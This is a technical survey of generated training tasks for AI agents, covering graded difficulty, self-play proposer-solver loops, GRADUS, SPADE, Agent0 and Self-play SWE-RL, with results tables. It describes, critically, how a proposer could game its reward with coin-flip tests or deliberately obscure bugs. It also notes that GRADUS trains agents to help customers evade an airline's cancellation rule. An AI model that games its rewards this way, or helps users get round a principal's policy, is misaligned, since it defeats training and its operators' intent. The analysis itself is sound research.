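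Training on an even mixture of lengths did even worse, scoring 12.7% on pairs and zero on chains of five. This is far below the untrained model, so that run may have gone badly, and the comparison probably overstates the benefit of the staged order. The staged model still failed more than 90% of the longest chains it had trained on.

A program can also generate problems at any chosen difficulty. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) has 400 hand-written problem generators, each with a whole number d that sets the difficulty. In the sorting generator, a higher d gives a longer list. Training starts at level 0. When the model gets at least 90% of problems right at the hardest unlocked level, the program unlocks the next one. It drops the easiest levels once the range becomes too wide.

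Zeng and colleagues designed each scale so that a model able to solve the harder problems must also be able to solve the easier ones. An airline version could vary how many bookings a customer has when they ask to "cancel all my trips except the one to Boston".

A fixed range of levels worked less well. On sorting and multiplication, a narrow, easy range soon gave the model nothing more to learn, and a very wide one wasted most attempts on problems that were too hard. It would also be hard to choose one good range for many generators, because after 400 training steps on 256 generators, the highest unlocked level varied from 0 to 12. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all these levels but still gave worse results than adjusting each generator separately.

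In a larger test, training with the 400 generators raised a model's average over six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Further training on the model's original data added 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing. The model had already stopped improving on that data, so the difference reflects both adjustable difficulty and new material. The experiments with fixed ranges are better evidence for the effect of adjusting difficulty.

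Both projects use reasoning problems that don't involve tools. Their designers could control difficulty precisely, because a problem's content hardly mattered as long as a program could compute or check the answer. In an airline task, each added step also has to make sense under the airline's policy.

### Building harder tasks from the airline's rules

Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed GRADUS, which takes an existing environment and uses its rules to work out what an agent needs to practise. It needs no example tasks. A language model, called the proposer, reads the policy, the code of the tools and the structure of the database. For each action, it writes a "guarded operator", which lists the conditions that matter and what should follow from each:

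g(a) = {r₁ ⇒ q₁, r₂ ⇒ q₂, …}

Here a is the action, each r is a condition and each q is its consequence, such as a refund, a change to the database or a refusal. In the airline environment, an agent may cancel a booking if the customer made it within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the cabin is business class, or insurance covers the customer's reason. The customer must also not have flown any part of the trip. The cancellation tool doesn't enforce these rules, so the agent has to check them.

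Writing the operators this way shows how one action affects another. For example, changing a booking's cabin to business class satisfies one of the conditions for cancelling it. If an agent would have to refuse to cancel an economy booking, it can therefore upgrade the booking first and then cancel it.

GRADUS first has the proposer write simple task outlines for each operator. A coverage record lists which rules and outcomes the outlines already include, and the proposer sees this list so that it can fill the gaps. A program then chooses how to extend each outline. A causal extension adds an action whose result matters for another, a parallel extension adds an independent request, and a repeated extension applies an action to a whole set of bookings. The proposer writes the extension or declines if it would make no sense. Because the program makes the choice, the proposer can't keep returning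 to the same few patterns. Ping and colleagues illustrate the process with this sequence:

| Depth | Extension | What the customer wants and what the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The customer wants to cancel an old, uninsured economy booking after a change of plans. The agent must refuse. |
| 1 | Causal | The customer asks for a way round the rule. The agent suggests upgrading to business class and then cancels. |
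| 2 | Parallel | The customer also wants to change the baggage on another booking. |
| 3 | Causal | The customer wants a replacement flight, but the agent finds that it has too few seats. |
| 4 | Repeated | The customer wants to cancel every booking except one. The agent can cancel some directly, must upgrade one first, and must refuse another because the customer has already flown part of it. |

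Finally, GRADUS varies how the customer expresses the request without changing the required actions. In the finished example, the customer accepts the upgrade only if it costs less than $300, gives the number of bags relative to an allowance the agent has to look up, and twice pushes for compensation that the policy forbids.

The upgrade at depth 1 resembles the route that a τ²-bench verifier rejected and Anthropic's model card described as a loophole. The reference solution in GRADUS requires this upgrade. If an airline intended its rule to stop such cancellations, it would be training its agent to help customers get around the rule.

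### Repairing hard tasks instead of discarding them

An outline such as the one above contains no real bookings or prices. Turning it into a usable task takes three steps:

1. The proposer inspects the database, writes a specific task and gives a reference solution. A program runs the solution to confirm that the tools accept it.
2. A solving agent attempts the task several times in conversation with a simulated customer. It never sees the reference solution. Another model evaluates each attempt and gives feedback for the next.
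3. A program runs the reference solution and the best attempt from the same starting state. It accepts the task if both lead to the same result and the attempt passes the policy checks. Otherwise, a model examines the differences and decides whether to revise the task or look for a better attempt.

The first version of the airline example had two faults. One booking was supposed to include a flight that the customer had already taken, but the database listed that flight as cancelled by the airline, so the agent was right to cancel the booking. The customer was also supposed to find no acceptable replacement flight, but other options were available. The proposer chose new bookings, but a connecting flight was still possible, so it specified that the customer would accept only a direct economy flight. After that change, the two final databases matched, and GRADUS accepted the task.

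Many other systems would have discarded this task after its first failure. Ping and colleagues argue that this removes the hardest tasks, because tasks that combine more rules give the proposer and the solver more chances to make mistakes. Suppose a designer writes 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and 90 of the easy ones but only 30 of the hard ones pass the check the first time. If the failed tasks are discarded, hard tasks make up a quarter of the training set instead of half.

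In GRADUS, medium-hard and hard tasks made up 41% of those accepted in the first round, 75% of those recovered in the second and 83% of those recovered in the third. Repair clearly preserves difficulty, but it improved the trained model only modestly. In one experiment, a model with 30 billion parameters scored 38% on τ²-bench's telecom tasks before training. Training on first attempts, with no checking or repair, raised the score to 65%, which was most of the total improvement. Choosing among parallel attempts raised it to 68%, adding feedback and retries to 71%, and adding task repair to 75%.

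The reference solution and an attempt can also agree and both be wrong. Ping and colleagues used the same process to create difficult test tasks and asked two people to review them. The reviewers considered the reference outcome wrong in 10.9% of their judgements on airline tasks. The sample contained only tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 matched the reference in at most five of eight attempts, and a wrong reference makes such disagreement more likely.

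### What agents gained from GRADUS

The researchers compared GRADUS with three other ways of writing tasks, using the same proposer (Opus 4.5), the same 8-billion-parameter student and the same amount of training data. They tested the students on τ²-bench and on CAR-bench, whose tasks involve a voice assistant in a car. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| How the proposer wrote the training tasks | τ²-bench | CAR-bench |
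|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 40 | 37 |
| Freely, from the policy, tools and database structure | 52 | 38 |
| From a graph of the tools | 58 | 44 |
| By exploring first, then writing a request to fit its actions | 67 | 52 |
| With GRADUS | 83 | 69 |

GRADUS's advantage of 16 or 17 points over the best alternative is much larger than the variation between test runs, but it reflects the whole system, not graded difficulty alone. GRADUS probably also used more calls to Opus 4.5 for each accepted task, because it retries and repairs, and matching the amount of data doesn't correct for that.

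The 30-billion-parameter student's success rate rose from 59% to 89% on τ²-bench and from 47% to 83% on CAR-bench. Most of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning on accepted demonstrations, which brought the student to 84% and 76%. Reinforcement learning then added five and seven points. It started from an already strong model and used mainly the deepest tasks, so its smaller gain doesn't make it the weaker method. It helped especially on CAR-bench's hallucination tasks, raising success from 74% to 91%.

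In these runs, Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote the tasks and supplied the demonstrations. It scored 90% on τ²-bench and 72% on CAR-bench, so the student roughly matched it on the first and beat it on the second. With the weaker Qwen3-235B as proposer, the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter student scored 76% and 62%, also above the proposer's 64% and 52%.

The student can outperform its teacher because the demonstrations come from repeated attempts. Qwen3-235B solved 61% of airline tasks on its first try, 84% in at least one of four tries, and 88% when it also received feedback. Fine-tuning on the successes helps the student solve tasks on its first try that the teacher solves only in some of its attempts.

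The proposer's ability also limited how far GRADUS could extend a task. Opus 4.5 produced 156 accepted airline tasks at depth 4, and Qwen3-235B produced 39. The students did not train on the benchmark tasks, but they practised with the same tools and policies that the tests used. The results therefore show only how well an agent can master a known environment.

### Evolving terminal tasks over many generations

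GRADUS keeps the environment fixed, but Liu and colleagues also describe approaches that change it. One of these, Tencent's environment evolution (September 2026), is for agents that work in a computer terminal. A group of cooperating agents makes each environment slightly harder, checks the result, and repeats this to produce 15 generations from every starting task. The tasks are off-policy because the method doesn't use the learner's own attempts.

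The method makes tasks harder in three directions: length, scenario and skill. If the pass rate is roughly the product of the probabilities of passing each step, a longer task adds factors to that product, while an unfamiliar scenario or a rarely needed skill lowers some of the existing factors. The agents can make edits of three sizes, and the default setting is called "high". For each generation, the system puts the three directions in random order and tries the next if one fails.

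The developers measured the effect of each direction with Claude Opus 5:

| Direction | Pass rate after the first edit | Turns after the first edit | Pass rate, average change over 15 edits | Turns, average change over 15 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −7.1 points | +9.4 | −4.8 points | +7.4 |
| Scenario | −4.7 points | +13.5 | −2.9 points | +9.5 |
| Skill | −4.0 points | +12.5 | −2.7 points | +10.6 |

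Each edit is small, but fifteen of them lower the pass rate by about 72 points when they lengthen the task, and by just over 40 in each of the other directions. Lengthening the task also added the fewest turns, so the number of turns is a poor guide to how much harder a task has become.

During training, a scheduler gives the learner the next generation of a task once more than six of eight attempts at the current one succeed. In the first 50 training steps, this produced more mixed groups, containing both successes and failures, than a random order did. The threshold is close to RLVE's 90%. Both schedulers move on while the learner can still learn from the current task, since by the formula for mixed groups, a group of eight attempts is mixed about 66% of the time at a pass rate of seven in eight and about 57% of the time at 90%.

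The developers compared environment evolution with two alternatives. All three methods used the same number of environments, with Claude Opus 5 as the builder. In co-evolution, the builder examined the learner's failures every 50 training steps and wrote new tasks aimed at its weaknesses. In the other alternative, the builder took two or three environments that the learner had failed and merged them into a single harder one. The table gives the peak scores in per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

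| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Environment evolution | 71.5 | 64.9 |
| Co-evolution | 62.9 | 55.1 |
| Merged environments | 60.0 | 52.8 |

Merging scored low because an agent that usually fails each of two tasks will almost always fail a task that combines them, so merging makes large jumps in difficulty where small ones are needed. More surprisingly, tasks made without reference to the learner did better than tasks aimed at its weaknesses. This may be because every evolved task already had a slightly harder successor, while the co-evolution system updated its tasks only every 50 steps.

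The developers tested the models every ten steps and reported the best result for each method, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. They also ran the competing methods themselves. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), another system for terminal agents, instead uses the results of the model being trained to decide whether to create a harder, easier or simply different version of each starting task, on the grounds that a fixed recipe ignores what the current model needs.

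As with GRADUS, a strong outside model built the tasks. Tencent's developers promised results for a model that builds the environments and learns from them, but they did not report any in the September version. Their experiments support graded practice, but don't show that a model could produce a graded series of tasks for itself.

### Where added difficulty goes wrong

Some combinations don't make sense. In the maths chain, the number of pages in a letter equals the number of dollars the customer still needs for a wallet. This is harmless in an arithmetic exercise but would be strange in a customer's request. Human reviewers of GRADUS's airline test tasks judged 27% of requests natural, 53% plausible but unusual, and 20% contrived, though they gave the same judgement in only 59% of cases. Many extensions had already failed for practical reasons. Of 212 evolved airline tasks, 84 could run,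 and reviewers eventually agreed that 25 of the difficult ones were correct.

A new requirement may also add no work. Suppose the designer extends the airline task with "and make sure I'm not flying on 20 May". The old solution, which moves the Los Angeles flight to 21 May, still passes. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) has an agent check whether the solution to the original task already meets the new requirement, and then identify what further analysis, implementation or checking the extension should require.

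Making a task easier can go wrong in a similar way. If agents fail because they can't work out which booking the customer means, the designer could give the reservation number in the request. The pass rate would rise, but the agent would no longer practise finding the booking. In *DAEDALUS* (2026), an agent designs tasks and revises them when they turn out too hard or too easy. Its instructions forbid it to name the records or spell out the steps. To make a task easier, it is told to reduce the amount of material or remove a requirement.

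Even a sound extension affects models differently. *Agentick* (2026) tested four agents on the same 37 tasks, each with four levels of difficulty. All four did worse at each higher level, but by different amounts. From easy to medium, the success rate of GPT-5 mini fell from 49% to 33%, while that of an agent trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, fell from 61% to 28%. Measured by these drops, the first increase in difficulty was about twice as large for the PPO agent as for GPT-5 mini. The PPO agent was also behind GPT-5 mini at the two harder levels.

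## Agents that set tasks for themselves

GRADUS and Tencent's environment evolution both relied on a strong outside model to write tasks. In a proposer-solver loop, one copy of the learner, the proposer, writes tasks, and another, the solver, attempts them. The two may share all their parameters and differ only in their prompts. Such a loop could keep producing suitable practice as the learner improves, without help from a stronger model. Its weak point is the proposer's reward, because a valid and difficult task can still teach the solver nothing.

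### The loop, step by step

A typical loop has six steps:

1. The proposer receives material to build on, such as an airline's tools and database, a software repository or a document.
2. It explores this material and writes a task with a verifier and often a reference solution.
3. A program checks the task. At a minimum, the code must run. Stricter systems also require the reference solution to pass.
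4. The solver attempts each valid task several times without seeing the solution.
5. The solver earns a reward for each success, and the proposer earns one that depends on the solver's pass rate.
6. The training algorithm updates one or both roles, and the loop starts again.

The proposer can set tasks it couldn't reliably solve, because it can choose the outcome before it writes the request. In the airline system, it would first pick a booking to cancel, and the solver would then have to find that booking and the rule that permits the cancellation.

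### Why rewarding failure produces impossible tasks

If the proposer's reward is the solver's failure rate, an impossible task always earns the maximum reward of 1. A solvable task earns less, and its reward falls further as the solver improves.

Suppose the proposer writes four tasks with pass rates of 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%. Their rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. GRPO compares each reward with the average of 0.625, so the impossible task gets the largest advantage, and the update makes similar tasks more likely. Repeated updates push the proposer towards writing only impossible tasks, from which the solver learns nothing. Requiring a working reference solution blocks some of these tasks, but not those whose instructions omit something the solver needs.

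A common remedy is to reward p(1 − p), which is zero for impossible and mastered tasks and highest at 50%. This is the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1, so it measures how much the solver's attempts differ. A simple model of learning leads to the same expression. Let x be the log-odds of success, so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Then

dp/dx = p(1 − p)

If training raises x by 0.1, the pass rate rises by about 2.5 percentage points from 50% but only 0.1 points from 1%.

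Other systems aim for a chosen pass rate. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, train a model to insert bugs into software and repair them. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

- −1 if the bug fails the validity checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

This seems to favour bugs that the solver almost never repairs. But with eight attempts per bug, the solver will often fail all eight on a very hard one, which costs the proposer 0.8. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives an expected reward for a valid bug of

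R(p) = 1 − 1.8[p + (1 − p)⁸]

This is highest at p = 1 − 8^(−1/7), or about 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2. The table compares the three rewards.

| Solver's pass rate | 1 − p | p(1 − p) | Expected reward in Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.28 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.62 |
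| 100% | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |

All three depend only on the pass rate, so a proposer can still earn a high reward by setting tasks whose outcomes are random. Wei and colleagues describe how this could happen in software. The proposer could write a test that passes at random with the probability that earns the highest reward. If tests must be repeatable, it could derive the random number from the text of the submitted code, so that each repair gets its own fixed result. If it can't change the tests, it could hide a random failure in the program and make the code too obscure to repair. The solver can't improve on any of these tasks. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that more self-play isn't always better, although it can be in Go. They recommend basing tasks on varied real material and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions.

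### Tasks that include tests of their own verifier

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, focused on making tasks valid and did not train the proposer. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in both roles. The proposer explores an environment with its tools, then writes an instruction, a Python verifier, an example solution and three failure cases. In the airline example, the verifier would look up both bookings, the solution would call the tools to change and cancel them, and a failure case might charge the wrong card. A program accepts the task only if the solution passes and every failure case fails. Otherwise it returns the error to the proposer, which can revise the task.

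Few tasks met all these conditions. The verifier ran for 47.7% of tasks, the solution also passed for 9.5%, and 5.2% also met the condition on failure cases.

One researcher hand-labelled 50 rollouts of retail tasks for each version of the filter. Requiring an example solution removed many impossible tasks but increased false positives, because a verifier that accepts almost anything also accepts the example solution. Tasks with such verifiers therefore made up a larger share of those that remained. The failure cases eliminated false positives from the sample, but many unfair failures remained, mostly because the instruction lacked necessary information. For example, one task asked the agent to return one of the customer's latest orders but didn't specify which. The example solution doesn't expose this fault, because the proposer already has the order number when it writes the solution.

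Zhou and colleagues generated 800 tasks and 12,000 rollouts and fine-tuned the model on the successful ones. They also tried demonstrations from the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The table gives average success rates in per cent on existing test tasks. The retail and airline tasks come from τ-bench.

| Environment | Before training | Trained on its own rollouts | Trained on the larger model's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
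| Calculation | 20.3 | 31.8 | 43.2 |
| Web browsing | 16.2 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| Retail | 8.9 | 13.0 | 28.9 |
| Airline | 2.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Average | 12.0 | 23.5 | 32.2 |

The average nearly doubled without a stronger model, but web browsing contributed more than 60% of the gain. The airline result corresponds to an increase from about three successes to five in 120 attempts, which could easily be chance. The larger model's advantage is also smaller than the last column suggests, because those results came from training on its failed attempts as well as its successes. Training only on its successes, as in the self-improvement runs, brought the average to 27.8%.

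The checks mattered a lot. In an earlier method, the same 8-billion-parameter model wrote instructions without exploring first and then judged its own attempts, which raised the average only from 12.0% to 12.9%.

The number of different tasks also mattered. In the calculation environment, collecting more rollouts on 200 tasks slightly lowered test scores, while doing so on 800 tasks raised them steadily. Another set of 800 tasks, which the model wrote by imitating hand-written examples, gave better results than the tasks it devised itself. Training on all four environments together was no better than training on each separately. The model mostly learned things specific to one environment, such as how a particular hotel-booking tool accepts its arguments.

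The model wrote its tasks once and never revised them using what it had learned. The experiment shows that a model can benefit from tasks it sets itself, but it does not show whether repeating the process would keep helping.

### Inserting and repairing software bugs

Wei and colleagues train both roles together and keep generating new tasks. Their 32-billion-parameter model, from Meta's Code World Model project, receives a software repository with everything installed but no instructions for running its tests. As proposer, it works out how to run the tests, then submits a change that breaks the program and a second change that deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. It also submits a script for running the tests, a list of test files and a program that reads the results.

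The solver receives the broken program with the weakened tests. Its instructions are the original tests that the proposer removed, with no description of the bug in ordinary language. Before checking a repair, the system restores the original test files, so the solver can't pass by editing them. The system also deletes the repository's history, where the solver might otherwise find the correct code.

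A bug has to pass several consistency checks:

- Enough tests must pass on the original program.
- The bug must change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of those tests fail.
- Weakening the tests must make some of the failures disappear.
- Each changed file must contribute to the bug. A program restores one file at a time, and at least one failing test must then pass.

The last check stops the proposer from padding a small bug with irrelevant changes. But as Wei and colleagues describe it, the check would also reject a bug if every failing test could be fixed only by repairing two files together. Long tasks are difficult partly because their steps depend on each other in this way.

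When the solver fails to repair a bug, the code it leaves behind can become the starting point for a new task. The bugs in these tasks, called second-order bugs, resemble the mistakes programmers make while trying to fix something else. Wei and colleagues do not go beyond second-order bugs, because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

The model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The 10.4 points are the improvement over the starting model, which the paper's abstract calls "self-improvement", and not the lead over training on human data, though secondary accounts disagree about this. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the gain. The paper also trained another copy of the model in the same environments, using issue descriptions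 and tests that people had written or selected. Self-play stayed ahead of this copy throughout training, but the paper shows the lead only as curves. Both benchmarks describe issues in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did, so the skill also carried over to a different kind of instruction.

The proposer needed detailed guidance. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the proposer produced trivial one-line edits, such as changing a variable's starting value from 0 to 1, and the solver learned least. Telling the proposer to remove substantial pieces of code while keeping the program runnable worked better, and combining these removals with reversals of past changes to the repository worked best. The reward already penalised bugs that the solver always repaired, but this did not prevent the trivial edits.

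The model did almost as well when Wei and colleagues dropped the reward for difficulty and rewarded the proposer only for producing a valid bug. They suggest that a single noisy pass rate gives the proposer too little information about what made a bug hard. The choice between p(1 − p) and another target may therefore matter less in practice than the theory implies, at least when the prompts and checks already produce useful tasks.

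Training only on repairs worked less well than self-play, even though it used valid, solvable, deduplicated bugs from earlier self-play runs. Training only on inserting bugs made the model worse. Wei and colleagues attribute self-play's advantage to the changing supply of tasks, but also note that writing a bug requires useful skills, such as finding the relevant tests and understanding what they cover. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

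### Rewarding tasks that a hint makes easier

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, address the coin-flip problem by measuring whether information helps the solver. The proposer writes a complete environment as a Python program and then a short hint. The solver makes 16 attempts with the hint and 16 without it. The proposer's reward is based on the difference, which the researchers call regret:

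regret = average reward with the hint − average reward without it

In the airline environment, the hint might be to look up the booking time before deciding whether to cancel. The idea comes from PAIRED, which uses the gap between two agents' scores, but SPADE gets both scores from the same model. As in PAIRED, the gap should be zero for tasks that are impossible or already mastered. It should also be zero for predicting a fair coin flip, since no strategy can do better than chance.

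The researchers prove that, in an idealised version of this game, the solver performs as well as possible on every valid environment once neither the proposer nor the solver can gain by changing its behaviour. If regret remained on any environment, the proposer could earn more by setting that one. The proof assumes that a hint always brings the solver to its best possible performance and that the solver can learn to do equally well without hints. In practice, regret was negative for long stretches for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which means that the hints often made the solver do worse.

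SPADE's training reward also leaves part of the coin-flip problem unsolved. Regret has a weight of 0.4. The other 0.6 goes to a term that is highest when the solver wins 40% to 60% of attempts, and a task decided by a coin flip earns that term in full. Such a task can also earn some of the regret term by chance. If rewards are 0 or 1, the difference between two averages of 16 coin flips has a standard deviation of about 0.18, which is larger than the 0.15 used to scale regret.

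SPADE also gives the proposer documents from a large text collection and a memory of past environments and their regret scores. It updates the proposer several training steps after the proposer writes an environment, so that the reward can reflect the solver's success over the whole period.

With a 30-billion-parameter model, practice in generated games raised the average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning from 50.2% to 58.3%. The same amount of training time on RLVE's hand-written problem generators gave 53.0%. The eight tests mainly involve answering questions. For agents, the researchers ran a separate version in which the proposer wrote environments with simulated tools and a series of user requests. Success rose from 49.0% to 54.7% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, from 49.0% to 52.6% on τ²-bench, and from 62.0% to 75.9% on ACEBench's agent tasks.

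The trained model improved on the starting model in tool use, but the researchers did not train a comparison model on fixed tool environments. They also designed the proposer's prompt for the same general type of task as the benchmarks, though the proposer was never given the benchmark tasks. The 3.6-point gain on τ²-bench is much smaller than GRADUS's 30-point gain with a student of the same size, but that student practised with the benchmark's own tools and policies and learned from a stronger model.

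The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the game version. The table gives each version's best average score on the eight tests.

| Version | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Reward based on changes in the solver's success, without hints | 55.9 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory | 53.2 |
| Fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
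| Untrained proposer without memory | 40.5 |

Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model, were less useful than the ones the learner kept writing for itself. But the GPT-5.5 version also had no memory and did not adapt to the solver, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference mattered. Choosing the best checkpoint by test score also makes all the trained versions look somewhat better than they are.

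Training with the untrained proposer without memory lowered the solver's score by almost 10 points. Its environments were as varied as those of the full system, so repetition doesn't explain the drop. Zhou and colleagues' untrained proposer did help. Its tasks had to pass tests of their verifiers, and the model trained only on successful attempts, whereas SPADE's games only had to run without crashing. Strict checks may make up for a weak proposer, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

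### Replacing the verifier with a majority vote

*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses no verifier. It trains two copies of the same model in turn, one as a proposer and the other as a solver. The proposer learns to write mathematics problems while the solver stays fixed. The solver then trains on a selection of problems from the fixed proposer. Both can run Python code.

For each problem, the solver gives ten answers, and the most common one becomes the label. If c is the share of answers that agree with it, the main part of the proposer's reward is

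1 − 2|c − 0.5|

The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers agree. It also rises if the solver uses its code tool and falls if the problem resembles others in the same batch.

This design favours problems whose labels are least reliable. Suppose the correct answer is 15, but five attempts give 12, three give 15 and two give other numbers. The system will treat 12 as correct, rewarding the five wrong attempts and penalising the three right ones. Xia and colleagues make smaller updates when agreement is low and let unlikely answers gain probability faster. Removing these two changes lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 58.2% to 56.2%.

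Some of the published example problems can't have a meaningful majority answer. One from the first round asks for a proof, and one from the third asks for the probability that certain points on a circle are blue but gives no rule for colouring them. Xia and colleagues present these examples as evidence that the problems became more complex, but an ill-defined question can also divide the solver's answers.

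The often-quoted gains of 18% in mathematics and 24% in general reasoning are relative increases over the starting model without the code tool. The mathematics average rose by 9 percentage points, from 49.2% to 58.2%, but giving the starting model the tool without further training raised it to 53.2%, so training accounts for 5 of those points. The average on the general tests rose from 29.6% to 36.7%, and the tool alone accounts for about 1.7 of those 7 points.

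Scores improved over all three rounds, with mathematics averages of 55.1%, 56.5% and 58.2%. Training the proposer also seems to have been important. With an untrained proposer, the mathematics average ended at 46.8%, below the starting model's, as in SPADE. But these problems needed only a few calls to a code tool, averaging 2.6 in the third round, and involved no database, customer or policy. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the same loop would improve an agent on long tasks.

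### Writing new tasks from the learner's failures

Some loops choose an agent's practice tasks based on its mistakes. WebRL, a 2024 system for web-browsing agents, generated new tasks from ones the agent had failed and used a trained model to judge whether later attempts succeeded. The new tasks target the agent's weaknesses, but they may be just as far beyond its ability as the ones it failed.

*GenEnv* (2025) trains a separate model to simulate the environment and generate tasks based on the agent's past performance. It rewards the simulator when a task's difficulty suits the agent's current ability, and gives no reward for tasks the agent always fails. This is meant to produce tasks at the level where the agent starts to fail.

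*CoEvolve* (2026) looks for useful signals in the agent's rollouts and uses them to guide a language model as it explores the environment again. It turns the findings into new tasks and validates them before adding them to the training set. For example, if the airline agent often cancelled bookings without checking their age, the language model could look for other bookings close to the 24-hour limit. New exploration can uncover situations that rewording old tasks would not.

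In Tencent's experiments, tasks aimed at the learner's failures were less effective practice than a graded series of tasks built without reference to those failures.

### Repetitive, badly matched and broken tasks

Proposers easily become repetitive. When SPADE's proposer had no documents to work from, it wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. By the researchers' measure of variety, 100 of its environments were equivalent to about four distinct ones, compared with 68 when it had documents. Liu, Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 blog post by Hamish Ivison that reports a similar loss of variety. Ivison found that proposers learned to exploit direct rewards for variety, and that giving them outside documents was the longest-lasting remedy.

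In Agent0, removing the penalty for similar problems lowered the average mathematics score from 58.2% to 47.9%. But the penalty only compares the wording of problems within one batch, so a proposer could avoid it by restating the same problem with different names.

Adaptive difficulty can make tasks repetitive. Wei and colleagues describe a "tunnel-vision" proposer that adjusts difficulty in only one way, for example by setting longer and longer multiplications or chaining together more and more tasks of medium difficulty. The pass rate stays on target while the solver practises a very narrow skill. A proposer of airline tasks could do the same by adding another booking to cancel whenever the solver improved. Making tasks gradually longer is therefore useful only if they also vary in other ways.

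Matching difficulty to the solver is hard even when tasks are varied. By the end of SPADE's main run, only about a third of each round's environment slots held environments where the solver won between 20% and 80% of attempts. The proposer did learn to avoid some easy tasks. The share of its physics environments that printed the formula the solver needed fell from 25% to 5%.

Many tool-use tasks can also be broken in ways unrelated to difficulty. SPADE's prompt lists several such faults for the proposer to avoid. A condition for success may already hold before the solver acts, so the solver gets credit for that step without doing anything. A verifier may search for a product name in a list that stores complete order records, so it never finds a match. A refund tool may need an identification number that no other tool saves, which makes the refund impossible. SPADE therefore uses a language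 model to look for impossible tool-use tasks after the automatic checks. In most of these loops, the learner also writes the verifier for its own practice. A later section covers what happens when such verifiers are wrong.

### What people and other models still supply

The learner sets its own tasks in all four systems described in detail, but people decide much of what those tasks can be.

| System | What people supplied | What other models supplied |
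|---|---|---|
| Self-Challenging Agents | Tools, databases, policies and example tasks in the prompt | Nothing in the self-improvement training; GPT-4o played the customer in the final τ-bench tests |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Repositories with their existing tests, ways of creating bugs, and minimum bug sizes | No separate teacher in the loop |
| SPADE | Collections of 15,000 documents, lists of skills or application areas, detailed prompts and target pass rates | A language model screened the tool-use tasks |
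| Agent0 | A code tool, a prompt asking for competition mathematics, and a reward for using the tool | GPT-4o compared answers with the correct ones |

Self-play SWE-RL sometimes depends on human data even where it seems independent of it. The system doesn't give the model a list of tests or instructions for running them, but the repository already contains tests written by programmers. Those programmers decided what the software should do, so the solver's reward still depends on their work. WebRL, GenEnv and CoEvolve also rely on people to design the training procedure, and CoEvolve needs an environment that its agent can explore.

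Training a proposer changes the tasks the learner trains on, which are part of the process that improves the learner. This could be a limited form of recursive self-improvement if later proposers set tasks that improved the learner more. Testing this would require training fresh copies of the starting model on tasks from an early and a late proposer, then comparing them. Agent0's results show only that the tasks became harder. Its first-round solver passed 64% of the first-round problems and 51% of the third-round problems, but these pass rates don't show whether training on the later problems would produce a better solver.

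## Building environments that work and have the right difficulty

An agent can learn from a task only if the task's environment works. Many generated environments don't. Most of the tasks generated by Zhou and colleagues' proposer, for example, failed the automatic checks. Developers now build thousands of environments, so they need ways to find the faulty ones without testing each by hand.

### One environment, from a forum question to its tests

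Builders of software and terminal environments usually start from source material, such as a question on a programming forum. They add a container, an instruction, a reference solution and a verifier. A container packages an operating system, programs and files so that a computer can start them in the same state any number of times.

*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes the main files of one such environment. It began with a question on the programming forum Stack Overflow from a newcomer to Java who wanted to convert a written date into a form that a program could use. In a related answer, a user warned that Java's calendar numbers months from zero, so January is month 0.

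Claude Opus 4.6 combined the two into a task in which an agent must repair a Java program that reads a log of ten events and reports how many happened in each month. The program crashes because it expects a different date format from the one in the log. Once the agent has fixed that, every month in the report is one too low. The second step depends on the first because the second bug stays hidden until the agent has fixed the crash.

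| Part | In the Java task | What can break | What catches or repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source material | The question, its accepted answer and three related questions | The answer is wrong or too short to support a task | Users' votes filter out weak answers, and related questions add material |
| Container | Ubuntu Linux, Java 17, the log and the faulty program | A package or file is missing | A model reads the error message and rebuilds the container |
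| Instruction | Repair the program and produce correct monthly totals | It omits something that the verifier requires | A second model compares it with failed attempts |
| Reference solution | A script that corrects the date format and adds 1 to the month | It fails the verifier | A program runs it |
| Verifier | Tests that read the finished report | It accepts an attempt that did no work | A program runs it on the untouched container |

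The last two rows describe the basic checks that most builders use. The reference solution must pass every test, and an agent that does nothing must pass none. In the Java task, an agent that does nothing fails because the report doesn't exist until the program has run.

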